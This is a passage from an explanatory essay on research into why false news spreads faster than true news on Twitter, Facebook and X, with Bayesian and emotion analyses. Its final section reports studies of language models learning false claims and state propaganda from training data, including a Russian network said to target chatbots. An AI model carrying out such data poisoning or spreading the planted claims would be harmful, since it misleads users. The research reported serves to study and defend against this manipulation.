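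Later notes give weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. One had 3,387 tweets whose "misleading" notes other volunteers had found helpful, and the other had 5,602 tweets with a "not misleading" note and at least five ratings. The tweets labelled misleading received fewer retweets and likes. With other factors held constant, they received about 33% fewer retweets between early October and early December 2022. The gap was about 25% in the three months before that, but it could have been due to chance.

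The result in Chuai and colleagues' data also depends heavily on which misleading tweets are included. Over the same months, tweets whose "misleading" notes were rated helpful received two to three times as many retweets as tweets whose "misleading" notes were not. The second group was six times as large, so a comparison that used every tweet any volunteer had called misleading would have put misleading tweets even further behind.

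### Facebook during the 2020 election

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, had much better data on the paths of reshares. Facebook records which post each user reshared from, so the team, which included employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, did not have to infer the links. The study covered about a billion posts that US adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021, with detailed data on the 12.1 million posts that had 100 or more reshares. Meta's partner fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these false, either directly or through a match with a post they had already rated.

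On average, the false posts had 682 reshares, political posts 697 and all posts 919. When the team compared posts with equal numbers of reshares, the false ones had spread through longer chains and had grown more slowly. The slower growth contradicts the 2018 study. The finding of longer chains differs from Juul and Ugander's result, in which false and true cascades of the same size looked alike.

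Fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 posts true, so the team mostly compared false posts with posts that nobody had checked. That comparison group is an advantage here because it includes the ordinary accurate news whose absence Boudry complained about, but it also includes false posts that fact-checkers missed.

But Facebook was limiting the spread of false posts. Its policy on repeat offenders reduced the visibility of a Page (the kind of account that celebrities and news outlets use) after two false ratings in 90 days, and of a Group after three. The policy did not cover ordinary users, who started 89% of the false posts in the data. A user can have at most 5,000 friends, while a Page can have unlimited followers, so a false post usually had to travel from friend to friend. González-Bailón and colleagues think this policy probably explains the long chains.

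The figures also changed when Facebook tightened its rules. Before 9 October 2020, false posts averaged 770 reshares and political posts 735. During the emergency measures around the election, from 9 October to 10 December, false posts averaged 495 and political posts 674. Other events in those months may have contributed, but so large a change is hard to reconcile with the idea that false stories have the same advantage in every setting.

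### Chile, and a count of likes

*A study on information disorders on social networks* (Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2023) partly supports the 2018 finding. It used verdicts from three Chilean fact-checking organisations on claims from October 2019 to October 2021, a period of mass protests, the pandemic and a presidential election. Its Twitter sample had 129 true items, 113 false ones and 65 imprecise ones, a far more even mix than in the other studies. False items took two hours to involve 3,000 users, while true ones took six.

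Even so, true items had slightly larger threads on average, with 485 users against 457 for false ones. A few true items about the start of Chile's Covid-19 health alert had very large threads, the largest with 14,237 users, while the largest thread for a false item had 3,570. Because the averages are below 500, very few items can have reached 3,000 users, so the difference in speed depends on a handful of threads.

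These threads also consist of replies, not retweets, so a thread about a false claim may grow quickly because people are disputing it. On Facebook, the same researchers found that false items averaged 19,347 reactions and true ones 5,401, but they had only 20 false items and 12 true ones. They judged the pattern to be weaker on Instagram.

The contrast between typical posts and the biggest ones is much sharper in FakeNewsNet, a public collection of news articles with true or false labels and data on the tweets about them. Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2026), in *From Veracity to Diffusion*, added up the likes on all the tweets in each article's history, which makes this a count by story and not by cascade:

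| Articles, ranked by likes | True articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 19.5 | 46.5 |
| Top 25% begin at | 1,515 | 295 |
| Top 10% begin at | 14,371 | 1,554 |
| Top 5% begin at | 59,315 | 2,828 |

The typical false article received more than twice as many likes as the typical true one, but the most popular true articles received far more likes than the most popular false ones. In the 2018 data, by contrast, nearly all the biggest cascades were false. This comparison counts likes rather than reshares, and FakeNewsNet, like the other datasets, is not a random sample of news. Still, in this table, which kind of story "spreads more" depends on whether one compares the typical stories or the biggest ones.

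Researchers studying X since its change of ownership have begun to examine its ranking software. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the recommendation program that X published in 2023 and used it to simulate the spread of posts about the 2024 US election. They classified posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to, so the study does not directly compare true and false claims. Low-credibility posts did not necessarily attract more engagement overall, but among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46% for high-credibility ones.

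X's program scores each post by predicting how likely a user is to like, retweet or reply to it, multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding up the results. A post can therefore score well on expected likes and retweets even if few people are likely to reply. In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts or even increased it. Their exposure fell under a rule that held a post back unless the program predicted enough replies and quote posts. If the simulation is right, the feed's design gives low-credibility posts some of their advantage, and a redesign could remove that part.

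### How much false political news people see

False stories can spread further than true ones and still make up little of what people see. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of all cascades were false and that the 2018 averages, 43 users per false cascade and 8 per true one, held everywhere. False cascades would then account for only about 10% of all participation, though that is five times their share of cascades.

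*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, disputes three widespread beliefs: that the typical person sees a lot of problematic material, that ranking software is mostly to blame when people do see it, and that wider problems such as polarisation stem mainly from social media. For the 2016 US election, Chuai and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American adult saw and remembered one false story, or perhaps several.

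Exposure to this material varies widely between people, which averages hide. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* cites a study of Twitter by Grinberg and colleagues (2019), which found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news during the 2016 campaign, and 0.1% for 80% of what circulated. González-Bailón and colleagues estimated that in 2020, fewer than 1% of Facebook users produced most of the content there that fact-checkers had rated false.

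Other researchers think such figures understate the problem. Ecker and colleagues argued in Nature, also in 2024, that online misinformation is a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think (quoted in Scientific American). *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), a commentary in a Harvard journal, describes the argument over the problem's extent as polarising for the field.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Budak and colleagues describe the average person's exposure. Even if that is low, a small group that sees a lot of false material and acts on it could threaten democracy. The paper that cites Grinberg and colleagues suggests that the danger may come from sustained contact with false news, and that isolated exposures have little practical effect.

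Estimates of exposure also depend on what researchers count as false. In the Facebook data, about 12 million widely shared posts had no verdict, and Meta did not let its partners fact-check politicians' own statements on their Pages. González-Bailón and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated the amount of false content. Although a small group of producers accounted for much of the false content, it reached millions of users. One post that fact-checkers rated false, about Kamala Harris's position on abortion, had 468,000 reshares.

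There is fairly strong evidence that a small minority produces and sees most of this content, but we can't tell from counts of views and shares how much harm it does.

### If a story went viral, is it probably false?

Suppose someone sees a post with thousands of reshares, remembers that false stories spread further, and concludes that the post is probably false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this reasoning is worth. In terms of odds, it is

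odds after = odds before × P(viral | false) / P(viral | true)

The "odds before" come from the base rate, which is the proportion of all such posts that are false, however far they spread. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a false post is to go viral than a true one.

In the 2018 data, about 1% of false cascades passed 1,000 users. The paper reports only that true cascades "rarely" did. If 0.1% of them did, the likelihood ratio is 10. In the checked sample, 77% of cascades were false. At that base rate, 10,000 cascades would include 7,700 false ones, of which 77 would pass 1,000 users, and 2,300 true ones, of which about two would. A cascade that passed 1,000 users would therefore be false about 97% of the time.

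If the base rate is 2%, which may be closer to an ordinary feed, the same 10,000 cascades include 200 false ones, of which two go viral, and 9,800 true ones, of which about ten do. About 17% of the viral cascades are false, compared with 2% of all cascades, so a viral post is more likely to be false than an average post but still much more likely to be true than false. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a viral post is more likely to be false than true only if the base rate exceeds about 9%.

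Even 17% may be too high, because the assumed 0.1% is the rate for true claims that fact-checkers had found doubtful. Ordinary true news may go viral more often. If 0.5% of it reached more than 1,000 users, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the probability would be about 4%.

The calculation goes in the opposite direction for the tweets that volunteers checked, 94% of which were misleading. Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated the expected number of retweets, not the chance of passing a threshold. But if misleading tweets were also 36.62% less likely to go viral, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.63, and learning that a tweet had gone viral would lower the probability that it was misleading from 94% to 91%.

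| Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a viral post is false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (checked Twitter sample) | 10 (partly assumed) | 97% |
| 2% (assumed) | 10 (partly assumed) | 17% |
| 2% (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 4% |
| 94% (tweets that volunteers checked) | 0.63 (assumed) | 91% |

The likelihood ratio also depends on the threshold for "viral". In the 2018 data, 39% of false cascades and 25% of true ones had at least one retweet, a ratio of only about 1.6. No true cascade reached more than 1,649 users, so above that size the ratio would be infinite, and every tweet with 2,000 retweets would have to be false. Many accurate tweets get more retweets than that, so the ratio clearly doesn't apply outside the sample.

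In the FakeNewsNet collection, false articles were up to twice as likely as true ones to pass 46 likes, but true articles were two to five times as likely as false ones to pass 2,828. So a modest number of likes there is slight evidence that an article is false, and a very large number is evidence that it is true.

A story's speed is harder to use than its size as evidence of whether it is true. The 2018 study reported that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, but calculating a likelihood ratio would require knowing what fraction of each reach 1,500 people within, say, an hour. The direction of the difference also varies between studies, since false posts grew faster than true ones in Chile and more slowly on Facebook. And some of the fastest stories are true reports of sudden events. In another of his examples, Boudry expects that news of a tsunami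 would reach millions of people within hours.

Direct evidence about a claim can easily outweigh all of this. In the case of Eric Tucker's tweet about the Austin buses, suppose Tableau was 1,000 times more likely to say it had hired the buses if it had than if it had not. That number is invented, but a company with 13,000 conference guests in the city would have been very unlikely to get away with such a lie. If we start from a 2% chance that the tweet was false and ignore its spread, Tableau's statement raises that chance to about 95%. Including the tweet's virality, with a likelihood ratio of 10, raises it to 99.5%.

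## Novelty and emotion as explanations

Popular accounts and bots did not explain why false stories drew more retweets. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories were more novel, meaning less like what a user had recently seen, and that people prefer to share novel information. They argued that new information helps people make decisions and that sharing it makes a person seem well informed. They compared stories with a sample of users' recent feeds, then looked for surprise and other emotions in the replies.

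### Comparing a story with a recent feed

Vosoughi and colleagues randomly chose 4,769 users who had retweeted a fact-checked story. Of these, 3,870 had retweeted a false one and 899 a true one. The researchers then randomly sampled 24,577 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before the retweet, because accounts they followed had posted them.

The researchers compared the tweets using a topic model, a program that learns which words tend to appear together and treats each group of words as a topic. They trained it on 10 million English-language tweets and set it to find 200 topics. The model then described every tweet by the proportion of each topic it contained.

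One of their measures of novelty was Kullback-Leibler divergence, which captures how much one set of proportions differs from another. If P stands for the topics in the story and Q for the topics in the user's feed,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)]

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of topic i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two mixtures are identical, and it grows as they diverge.

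Suppose there were only two topics, football and politics, and a user's recent feed was 80% football and 20% politics. A story that is 30% football and 70% politics would score 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A story that is 70% football and 30% politics is much closer to the feed and would score about 0.03.

The formula gives a slightly different answer if the story and the feed change places, so the researchers calculated it both ways and took the average. They also used two other measures of distance. For the invented example, the results would be:

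| Measure | Story with 30% football | Story with 70% football |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, story against feed | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Kullback-Leibler, average of both directions | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Information uniqueness (one minus cosine similarity) | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.15 | 0.01 |

False stories scored as more novel than true ones on every measure. The widest gap between the distributions for false and true stories was 43 percentage points for Kullback-Leibler divergence, 46 for information uniqueness and 42 for Bhattacharyya distance, compared with 13 for cascade size. The agreement between the novelty measures adds little evidence, though, because they all use the same topic proportions, and an error in those would affect every measure.

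### What a topic score misses

The topic model measures whether a tweet's topic is new to a reader, not whether its claim is surprising. By the evening of 9 November 2016, someone who followed political news had probably seen many tweets about the protests against Trump. Eric Tucker's tweet about the Austin buses would have scored as familiar, although its claim was new. A true, unremarkable tweet about a chess tournament would have scored as novel. A claim and its denial would also get nearly the same score, because they use nearly the same words, as in "the protesters came on hired buses" and "the protesters did not come on hired buses."

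Vosoughi and colleagues checked their topic model against another program that groups tweets by meaning, and the two groupings correlated at 0.63. This is evidence that the topics reflect what tweets are about, but it doesn't show that readers found the high-scoring stories surprising.

The estimate of what each user saw was also very rough, because a sample of about five tweets per user represented everything that person might have seen in two months. These errors partly cancel out across thousands of users, so they affect individual scores more than averages.

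The evidence linking novelty to sharing has a more serious gap. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that novel information is more likely to be retweeted, but their supplement shows that they scored only stories the sampled users did retweet. To find out whether novelty encourages retweeting, one would also need scores for stories that the same users saw but did not retweet. The researchers acknowledged that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets" or that it is the only reason false news is retweeted more often.

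### Why an invented story may be more novel

One reason to expect false stories to be more novel is that a true report has to fit what happened, and most events resemble earlier ones. Someone who invents a story can choose whatever details will attract the most attention. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, 2022) draws on older research about rumours to argue, similarly, that people who create false rumours often intend to deceive and have to compete for attention, so they design their stories to spread.

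The argument also applies to honest mistakes. Tucker believed what he posted. If a hundred people had guessed why those buses were there, most would have guessed something dull, such as a conference, and few of their followers would have retweeted it. Readers share the striking guesses, which are more likely to be wrong if the ordinary explanation is usually right.

People who invent stories still face a limit, because a story that nobody can believe may not spread far. In *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) studied 13,732 tweets that volunteers had marked as misleading during the Community Notes pilot. The volunteers also marked whether each tweet was easy to believe and whether it could do considerable harm. They rated 94% of the tweets believable, and these averaged 1,772 retweets, compared with 751 for the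 rest. After adjusting for much the same factors as in their 2022 study, Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated that believable tweets received about 217% more retweets, or roughly three times as many.

This is an association, and popularity may have influenced the ratings. A volunteer who sees that thousands of people have shared a tweet may conclude that people find it believable. When seven paid participants rated 150 of the tweets on a five-point scale, those the volunteers had marked believable averaged 3.61 and the others 3.25, a small difference compared with the threefold gap in retweets. Because the analysis includes no accurate tweets, it may help explain why some misleading posts spread more than others, but not why false stories spread more than true ones.

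If novelty and believability both help a story spread, the false story most likely to spread is one that is new to its readers but fits what they already suspect. The bus story was both new and believable to people who already doubted that the protests were spontaneous.

### Emotions in the replies

Readers may not notice the kind of novelty that a topic model measures, so Vosoughi and colleagues also looked at the replies to 18,645 false cascades and 3,499 true ones. They compared the words with a National Research Council of Canada dictionary that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions: anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. They used a similar list for hashtags. The replies to one tweet might be scored as 50% surprise, 30% fear and 20% sadness.

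Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust than replies to true stories, which expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Surprise differed most, with a maximum gap between the distributions of about 21 percentage points. The maximum gap was 10 points for disgust and between 4 and 6 for the other four emotions. Vosoughi and colleagues took the result for surprise as support for the idea that novelty drives sharing.

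Some people reply to a story in order to object to it, and they may not be the people who retweet it. Replies to false stories contained 13% more words of dissent than replies to true ones, while words of agreement were about equally common. Vosoughi and colleagues drew no conclusions from this because both sorts of word were rare. Still, some of the surprise and disgust may have come from readers reacting to a falsehood they had recognised, and those emotions would be weak evidence of why other people shared the story.

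### Surprise marks false stories but does not go with wide spread

An emotion can be more common in replies to false stories without helping those stories spread. In a hypothetical example, cascades with many surprised replies average 20 users, and cascades with few average 60. If 70% of false cascades and 40% of true ones have many surprised replies, and nothing else differs, false cascades average 32 users and true ones 44. Surprise is then a good sign that a story is false, but it reduces the spread of false stories.

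Pröllochs and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data and confirmed that surprise, fear and disgust were more common in cascades of false stories. They then estimated how each emotion related to a cascade's size, duration and structural virality, adjusting for the influence of the account that started it and for differences between stories. False stories spread more widely when the language around them expressed trust, anticipation or anger, and less widely when it expressed surprise, fear or disgust.

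| Emotion | Commoner in | Spread of false stories where it is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | False stories | Narrower |
| Fear | False stories | Narrower |
| Disgust | False stories | Narrower |
| Trust | True stories | Wider |
| Anticipation | True stories | Wider |
| Anger | True stories | Wider |
| Joy and sadness | True stories | No clear difference |

Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers built the scores. They arranged the emotions in opposing pairs (anticipation and surprise, anger and fear, trust and disgust, joy and sadness) and scored each cascade on the difference within each pair. More trust therefore counts the same as less disgust, so the wider spread for trust and the narrower spread for disgust are the same finding. They used pairs because the eight proportions always add up to one, which makes it impossible to estimate eight independent effects. As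 a check, they entered the eight emotions separately, and the results for trust, anticipation and anger remained.

General positivity followed a similar pattern. The language around false stories was more negative than around true ones, but false stories spread further when it was more positive. Pröllochs and colleagues report that false stories reached 61% more users for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of extra positivity. The 61% appears to measure the difference between positivity's effect on false stories and its effect on true ones, which spread further when the language was negative, so the increase among false stories alone would be smaller.

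All these emotion scores warrant caution. The dictionary counts single words and ignores context. In the examples Pröllochs and colleagues print, it counts "strike" as anger in a report of an air strike, and "food" as joy in a joke about the Food Network, a television channel. It counts "police", "law" and "official" as trust, so a high trust score may mean that people were discussing the authorities, not that they trusted the story. When Pröllochs and colleagues asked people to rate posts, the ratings correlated with the dictionary's scores at only 0.11 for positivity and 0.13 for emotions. They treat this as support for the method because the correlations were statistically significant, but correlations that small mean the scores capture very little of what readers perceive.

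The two analyses also may not have scored the same text. Vosoughi and colleagues counted about 22,000 true and false cascades with replies, but Pröllochs and colleagues excluded only 149 cascades for having no emotional words.

A study of misleading tweets gives the positivity result some support. Drolsbach and Pröllochs scored the tweets' own words and found that each standard deviation increase in positivity was associated with about 10% more retweets. Both this study and the reanalysis of the 2018 data show only associations, and neither was limited to politics.

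Surprise and disgust in the replies may show that readers don't believe a story, while trust may show that they have accepted it. That would fit the evidence that believable falsehoods spread furthest. On this evidence, though, the emotions that distinguish false stories from true ones don't explain why false stories spread more widely.

### Outrage and impulse

Outrage combines anger with the feeling that someone has done wrong, and many researchers think it helps falsehoods spread. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites research to support the view that online misinformation exploits outrage at the expense of accuracy. It also cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information. Like the 2018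 result on replies, that review shows that emotional language is common in falsehoods, but not that it makes people share them.

To show that outrage causes sharing, researchers would have to vary the outrage while keeping the claim the same. For example, they could randomly give readers a calm or an angry version of the same headline and count how many in each group share it. The consensus statement mentions experiments closer to this design, in which researchers induced emotional states in people and found greater belief in false news. Those experiments are better evidence about cause than any analysis of existing tweets, but they measured belief rather than sharing, and people can do either without the other.

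Pröllochs and Feuerriegel measured the time between each retweet in the 2018 data and the post it came from. The median was about four and a half hours for false stories and 46 minutes for true ones. If strong feelings made people pass on false stories without a pause, one might expect retweets of those stories to follow quickly.

The median retweet of a false story came 12 hours after the original post, compared with an hour and a half for a true one. This seems to contradict the finding that false stories reached 1,500 people sooner, but that comparison covered only the few cascades that grew so large. People also went on sharing false stories for longer, and those late retweets lengthened the typical delay. The delays don't rule out an impulsive reaction in the first minutes, but they suggest that part of the advantage of false stories came from their lasting appeal.

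### Inattention and gossip

People may also share false stories because they are not thinking about accuracy. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand are the best-known advocates of this view. *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making*, a review of research on misinformation, describes how this could happen. People tend to believe what they read, which is sensible because most of the people they deal with each day are honest. They could often recognize an unfounded claim if they stopped to think, but they don't. Repetition makes the problem worse because a claim seems truer when people have seen it before.

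Social media may encourage this inattention. A person who repeats a rumour aloud has to remember and retell it, as Pröllochs and Feuerriegel point out, and may notice that it makes little sense, whereas a retweet takes one click. People also often use social media for entertainment and are not in the mood to check anything.

Inattention can explain why being false reduces a story's shares so little. Suppose only one reader in ten is careful, and careful readers refuse to share four out of five false stories they would otherwise have shared. A false story would then lose 8% of its shares, and a slightly more striking claim could easily make up the loss. But inattention alone can't explain why people share false stories more than true ones. If nobody paid attention to accuracy, true and false stories of equal appeal would spread equally well. Something else has to make the false ones more appealing,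 and novelty is an obvious candidate.

Bourbon and Murimi go further and argue that truth is mostly irrelevant. They see sharing information online as a form of gossip, which people use to maintain friendships and show which group they belong to. They note that retweet data contain no evidence that anyone believed what they shared. Some people know that a story is false and spread it as propaganda. Others believe it without good reason, or don't care whether it is true. In their view, even sincere believers share a story for social purposes, such as supporting those who agree with them or fighting those who don't.

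This fits Juul and Ugander's finding that true and false cascades of the same size have nearly the same shape. Bourbon and Murimi say that if people share both kinds of story for the same social reasons, one would expect both to spread by the same mechanism. They concede that the higher reshare rate of false stories still needs an explanation, and suggest that false stories may be "more unusual or striking". So the gossip account also relies on something like novelty to explain the difference.

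The argument is conceptual and includes no new data. To test it, researchers would need to ask people both whether they believe a story and whether they would share it. If the argument is right, many people should be willing to share stories they doubt.

### Following the crowd

As a false story passes from one group of followers to another, more people with relevant knowledge see it, and some might recognise that it is false and decline to share it. Or people might take earlier shares as a sign that the story is true and share it too. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel call the first possibility collective intelligence and the second herd behaviour, and they tested both on 3.7 million retweets from the 2018 data.

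Researchers counted how many further retweets came directly from each retweet, then estimated how this number changed with the retweet's depth in the cascade and the time since the original post. They adjusted for the retweeter's followers, activity and verified status, and allowed for differences between cascades. At average depth and time since the original post, a retweet of a false story drew an estimated 22% more further retweets than a retweet of a true story.

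Both true and false stories were retweeted less as they moved further from the original tweet. An increase of one standard deviation in that distance, about one and a half steps, was associated with 27% fewer retweets for true stories and 12% fewer for false ones. If crowds were filtering out falsehoods as they spread, the decline should have been steeper for false stories. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel therefore concluded that sharing was at least partly herd behaviour. They suggest that uncertain people are more likely to follow others, and that false stories leave people more uncertain because they are more novel.

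For each standard-deviation increase in a cascade's age, retweets fell by about 4% for true stories and 8% for false ones. The drop may have been larger for false stories because corrections had begun to appear, or because false stories depended more on novelty, which wore off over time.

The depth result is decent evidence that long chains of sharing do not weed out falsehood. It is weaker evidence for herding because, as Pröllochs and Feuerriegel acknowledge, depth does not measure herd behaviour directly. Like-minded people may have kept sharing a false story because each of them independently liked it. The depths also depend on guesses about who retweeted from whom. The paper's text swaps the numbers of true and mixed cascades, but this looks like only a writing error, because the paper's average of 0.879 further retweets for true stories agrees with the 2018 totals.

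### Falsehoods that reassure

A different line of work suggests that people favour false claims when the truth is unwelcome. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (Krishna, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a warning and a reassurance compete for belief, and compares it with data from an online game.

In the game, 1,240 players in 54 groups had 75 seconds to decide whether to flee a disaster that might not come. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 to evacuate. Those who stayed kept their $2 if nothing happened and lost everything if the disaster struck. Players also earned 10 cents for each group member who acted correctly, so they had a reason to share good information. One player in each group knew the truth. Players could send a "Safe" or a "Danger" signal to the four people they were connected to.

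Even in the half of the groups that were heading for a disaster, 72% to 95% of the earliest signals were "Safe", depending on group size. As the game went on, false reassurance spread and held back the true warnings.

In the model, each reassuring neighbour counts 1.3 times as much as one who gives a warning. If someone has one neighbour of each kind and is persuaded by one of them, there is therefore about a 57% chance that it is the reassuring one. People in the model can also stay silent if they think those around them disagree. The model's predictions closely matched the course of the game, except in some comparisons for the smallest groups.

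Krishna and colleagues took the figure of 1.3 from players who decided alone, 57.2% of whom chose not to evacuate. They treat this as a sign of unrealistic optimism, but there is a simpler explanation. If a player thinks a disaster is as likely as not, staying is worth $1 on average and leaving is worth $1 for certain, so many people could reasonably have chosen to stay without being optimistic.

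In another experiment, 626 players went through four rounds, and rounds without a disaster strengthened their optimism more than disasters weakened it. Because the experimenters controlled when disasters happened, this is better evidence that experience affected later signals than a correlation in Twitter data would be. The model matches the game, but this does not prove that the mechanism is right. Krishna and colleagues call it one plausible explanation among others.

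The game didn't involve politics or Twitter. It also set a false message against a true one on the same question, whereas the 2018 study compared separate stories. Many false political stories alarm people rather than calm them, so the idea may apply best to claims that let people dismiss bad news. For example, the claim that somebody had paid the protesters in Austin gave Trump's supporters a reason to discount the protests.

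### What is specific to politics

Most of this evidence covers more than politics. The novelty and emotion scores in the 2018 study pool all topics, from urban legends to natural disasters, so they do not directly explain why the gap between false and true stories was widest in politics.

Partisan motives might be one explanation for why false political stories spread faster. The review *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* lists motivated cognition among the causes of belief in misinformation, and notes that claims matching a person's political views can trigger it. People accept such claims more readily and are less inclined to look for evidence against them. They may also share these claims to help their side, whether or not they believe them.

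People like true stories that favour their side as well as false ones, so partisanship alone would increase the sharing of both. It gives false stories an advantage only because people can invent a story that discredits an opponent when no true one is available. Partisanship also can't be the whole explanation, because false stories spread more than true ones on non-political topics too, though by a smaller margin.

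Some evidence links political misinformation to outrage. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* examined about 4,100 users and found that those more exposed to misinformation from politicians and other prominent political figures used more toxic language and expressed more moral outrage in their own tweets. Both associations were two to three times as strong after adjustment for the users' estimated ideology.

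This study did not measure how far any story spread, and its results are correlations. Exposure to such figures may make people angrier, but people who are already angry may also choose to follow them.

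## How false claims get into assistants' answers, and how often

People may share false stories because the stories are novel or because they help a political side. These motives don't apply directly to an AI assistant, which doesn't seek social approval or have a side to help. But language models learn from what people write, and they might have picked up people's preferences from it.

### Language models as social media users

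In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) built a small imitation of X in which language-model agents played the users. Each agent had a persona (such as age, income, hobbies and politics), a memory of earlier events and a place in a network of followers. A run started with 50 agents and lasted 40 steps, with up to two agents joining at each step. The agents saw news posts and could like, share, comment on or ignore them.

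About one post in ten was false. The false items came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and sells reliability ratings of news sources. The true ones came from major news outlets. With no fact-checking in the simulation, the agents shared very little of either:

| Model playing the users | True posts | Shares of true posts | False posts | Shares of false posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
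| GPT-4o | 450 | 84 | 50 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 378 | 55 | 42 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 378 | 14 | 42 | 0 |

True posts got more shares in total partly because there were nine times as many of them. They also got more shares per post, with about 13 per 100 true posts compared with 3 per 100 false ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The agents may share a post only when they are confident in it, and models tend to be less confident about false claims. Companies also train commercial models to be safe and helpful, which may make the models less likely to circulate doubtful material. The experiment did not test either explanation. Rerunning the simulation with models that have not had safety training could test the second.

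Four shares of false posts are very few to draw conclusions from. The true and false posts also differed in subject, because the researchers favoured popular, non-political articles for the true set. An agent that avoided controversy would have shared fewer of the false posts even if it didn't recognise that they were false.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers recruited 204 participants, gave each one a matching agent, and showed both the same 30 posts. On average, agents and people liked and commented about equally often, and people shared slightly more. But the averages don't separate true posts from false ones, so they can't show whether agents and people choose between them in the same way.

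*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models accurately simulate how people share false stories. When models imitated survey respondents, believing a false claim was much more closely tied to sharing it in their answers than in the real respondents' answers. If many people share stories they doubt, as Bourbon and Murimi argue, simulated users will not reproduce some of the sharing that makes false stories spread.

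Even if models have no bias toward false stories, they can repeat those that people introduce through training data, web search results or their own questions.

### Repetition in training text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of documents, many of them from the web. If a false claim appears as fact in enough of those documents, the model may learn to repeat it.

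The text used to train models contains false claims. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open training datasets for 12 disputed medical associations, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. They found a "non-negligible portion" of documents supporting disputed claims, which models could then repeat.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested the effect of such text more directly, using a real political rumour. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a language model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts. They then asked three versions of the model, trained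 with different random seeds, for 12 summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

After training on the false posts, the models mentioned the arson arrests in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected versions of the posts and one after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests never mentioned arson, yet answers to them contained 13 of the 15 false assertions. The models often repeated the story without the inflated number. However, the false passages made up 1.76% of the extra training text, a far larger share than one rumour could have in a commercial model's training text.

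State propaganda can appear in training data on a large scale. In a 2026 Nature paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared a large open training collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched. The match rate was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

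Waight and colleagues then trained an older open model, Llama-2-13b, further on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. Nine people compared these models' answers to the same questions in the two languages, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

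The results of the extra training are good evidence that repeated text changes answers. The comparisons between languages are correlational, because texts in two languages differ in many ways besides censorship. The study measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer doesn't have to contain a false claim.

True claims get repeated too, and models may have some tendency to favour them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on problems that appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. If the models had only matched frequencies, they would have given the correct answer 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random, though smaller models did no better than chance. In larger models, the correct answer lost its advantage over all the false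 answers combined when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn. A rumour that thousands of people repeat in nearly the same words is more like a patterned error than a random one.

*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that models were less likely to call a statement false if they estimated that it was common. But the researchers asked the models how common each statement was instead of counting how often it appeared in the training text, so the correlation may exist only because models rate plausible statements as common.

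A viral story is not necessarily common in training text. If 40,000 people retweet one post, the story reaches a large audience, but the web may gain only one new piece of writing. A claim can also appear in many articles without going viral. A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. That is about 17,000 articles per claim. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly.

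### Searches that find few reliable pages

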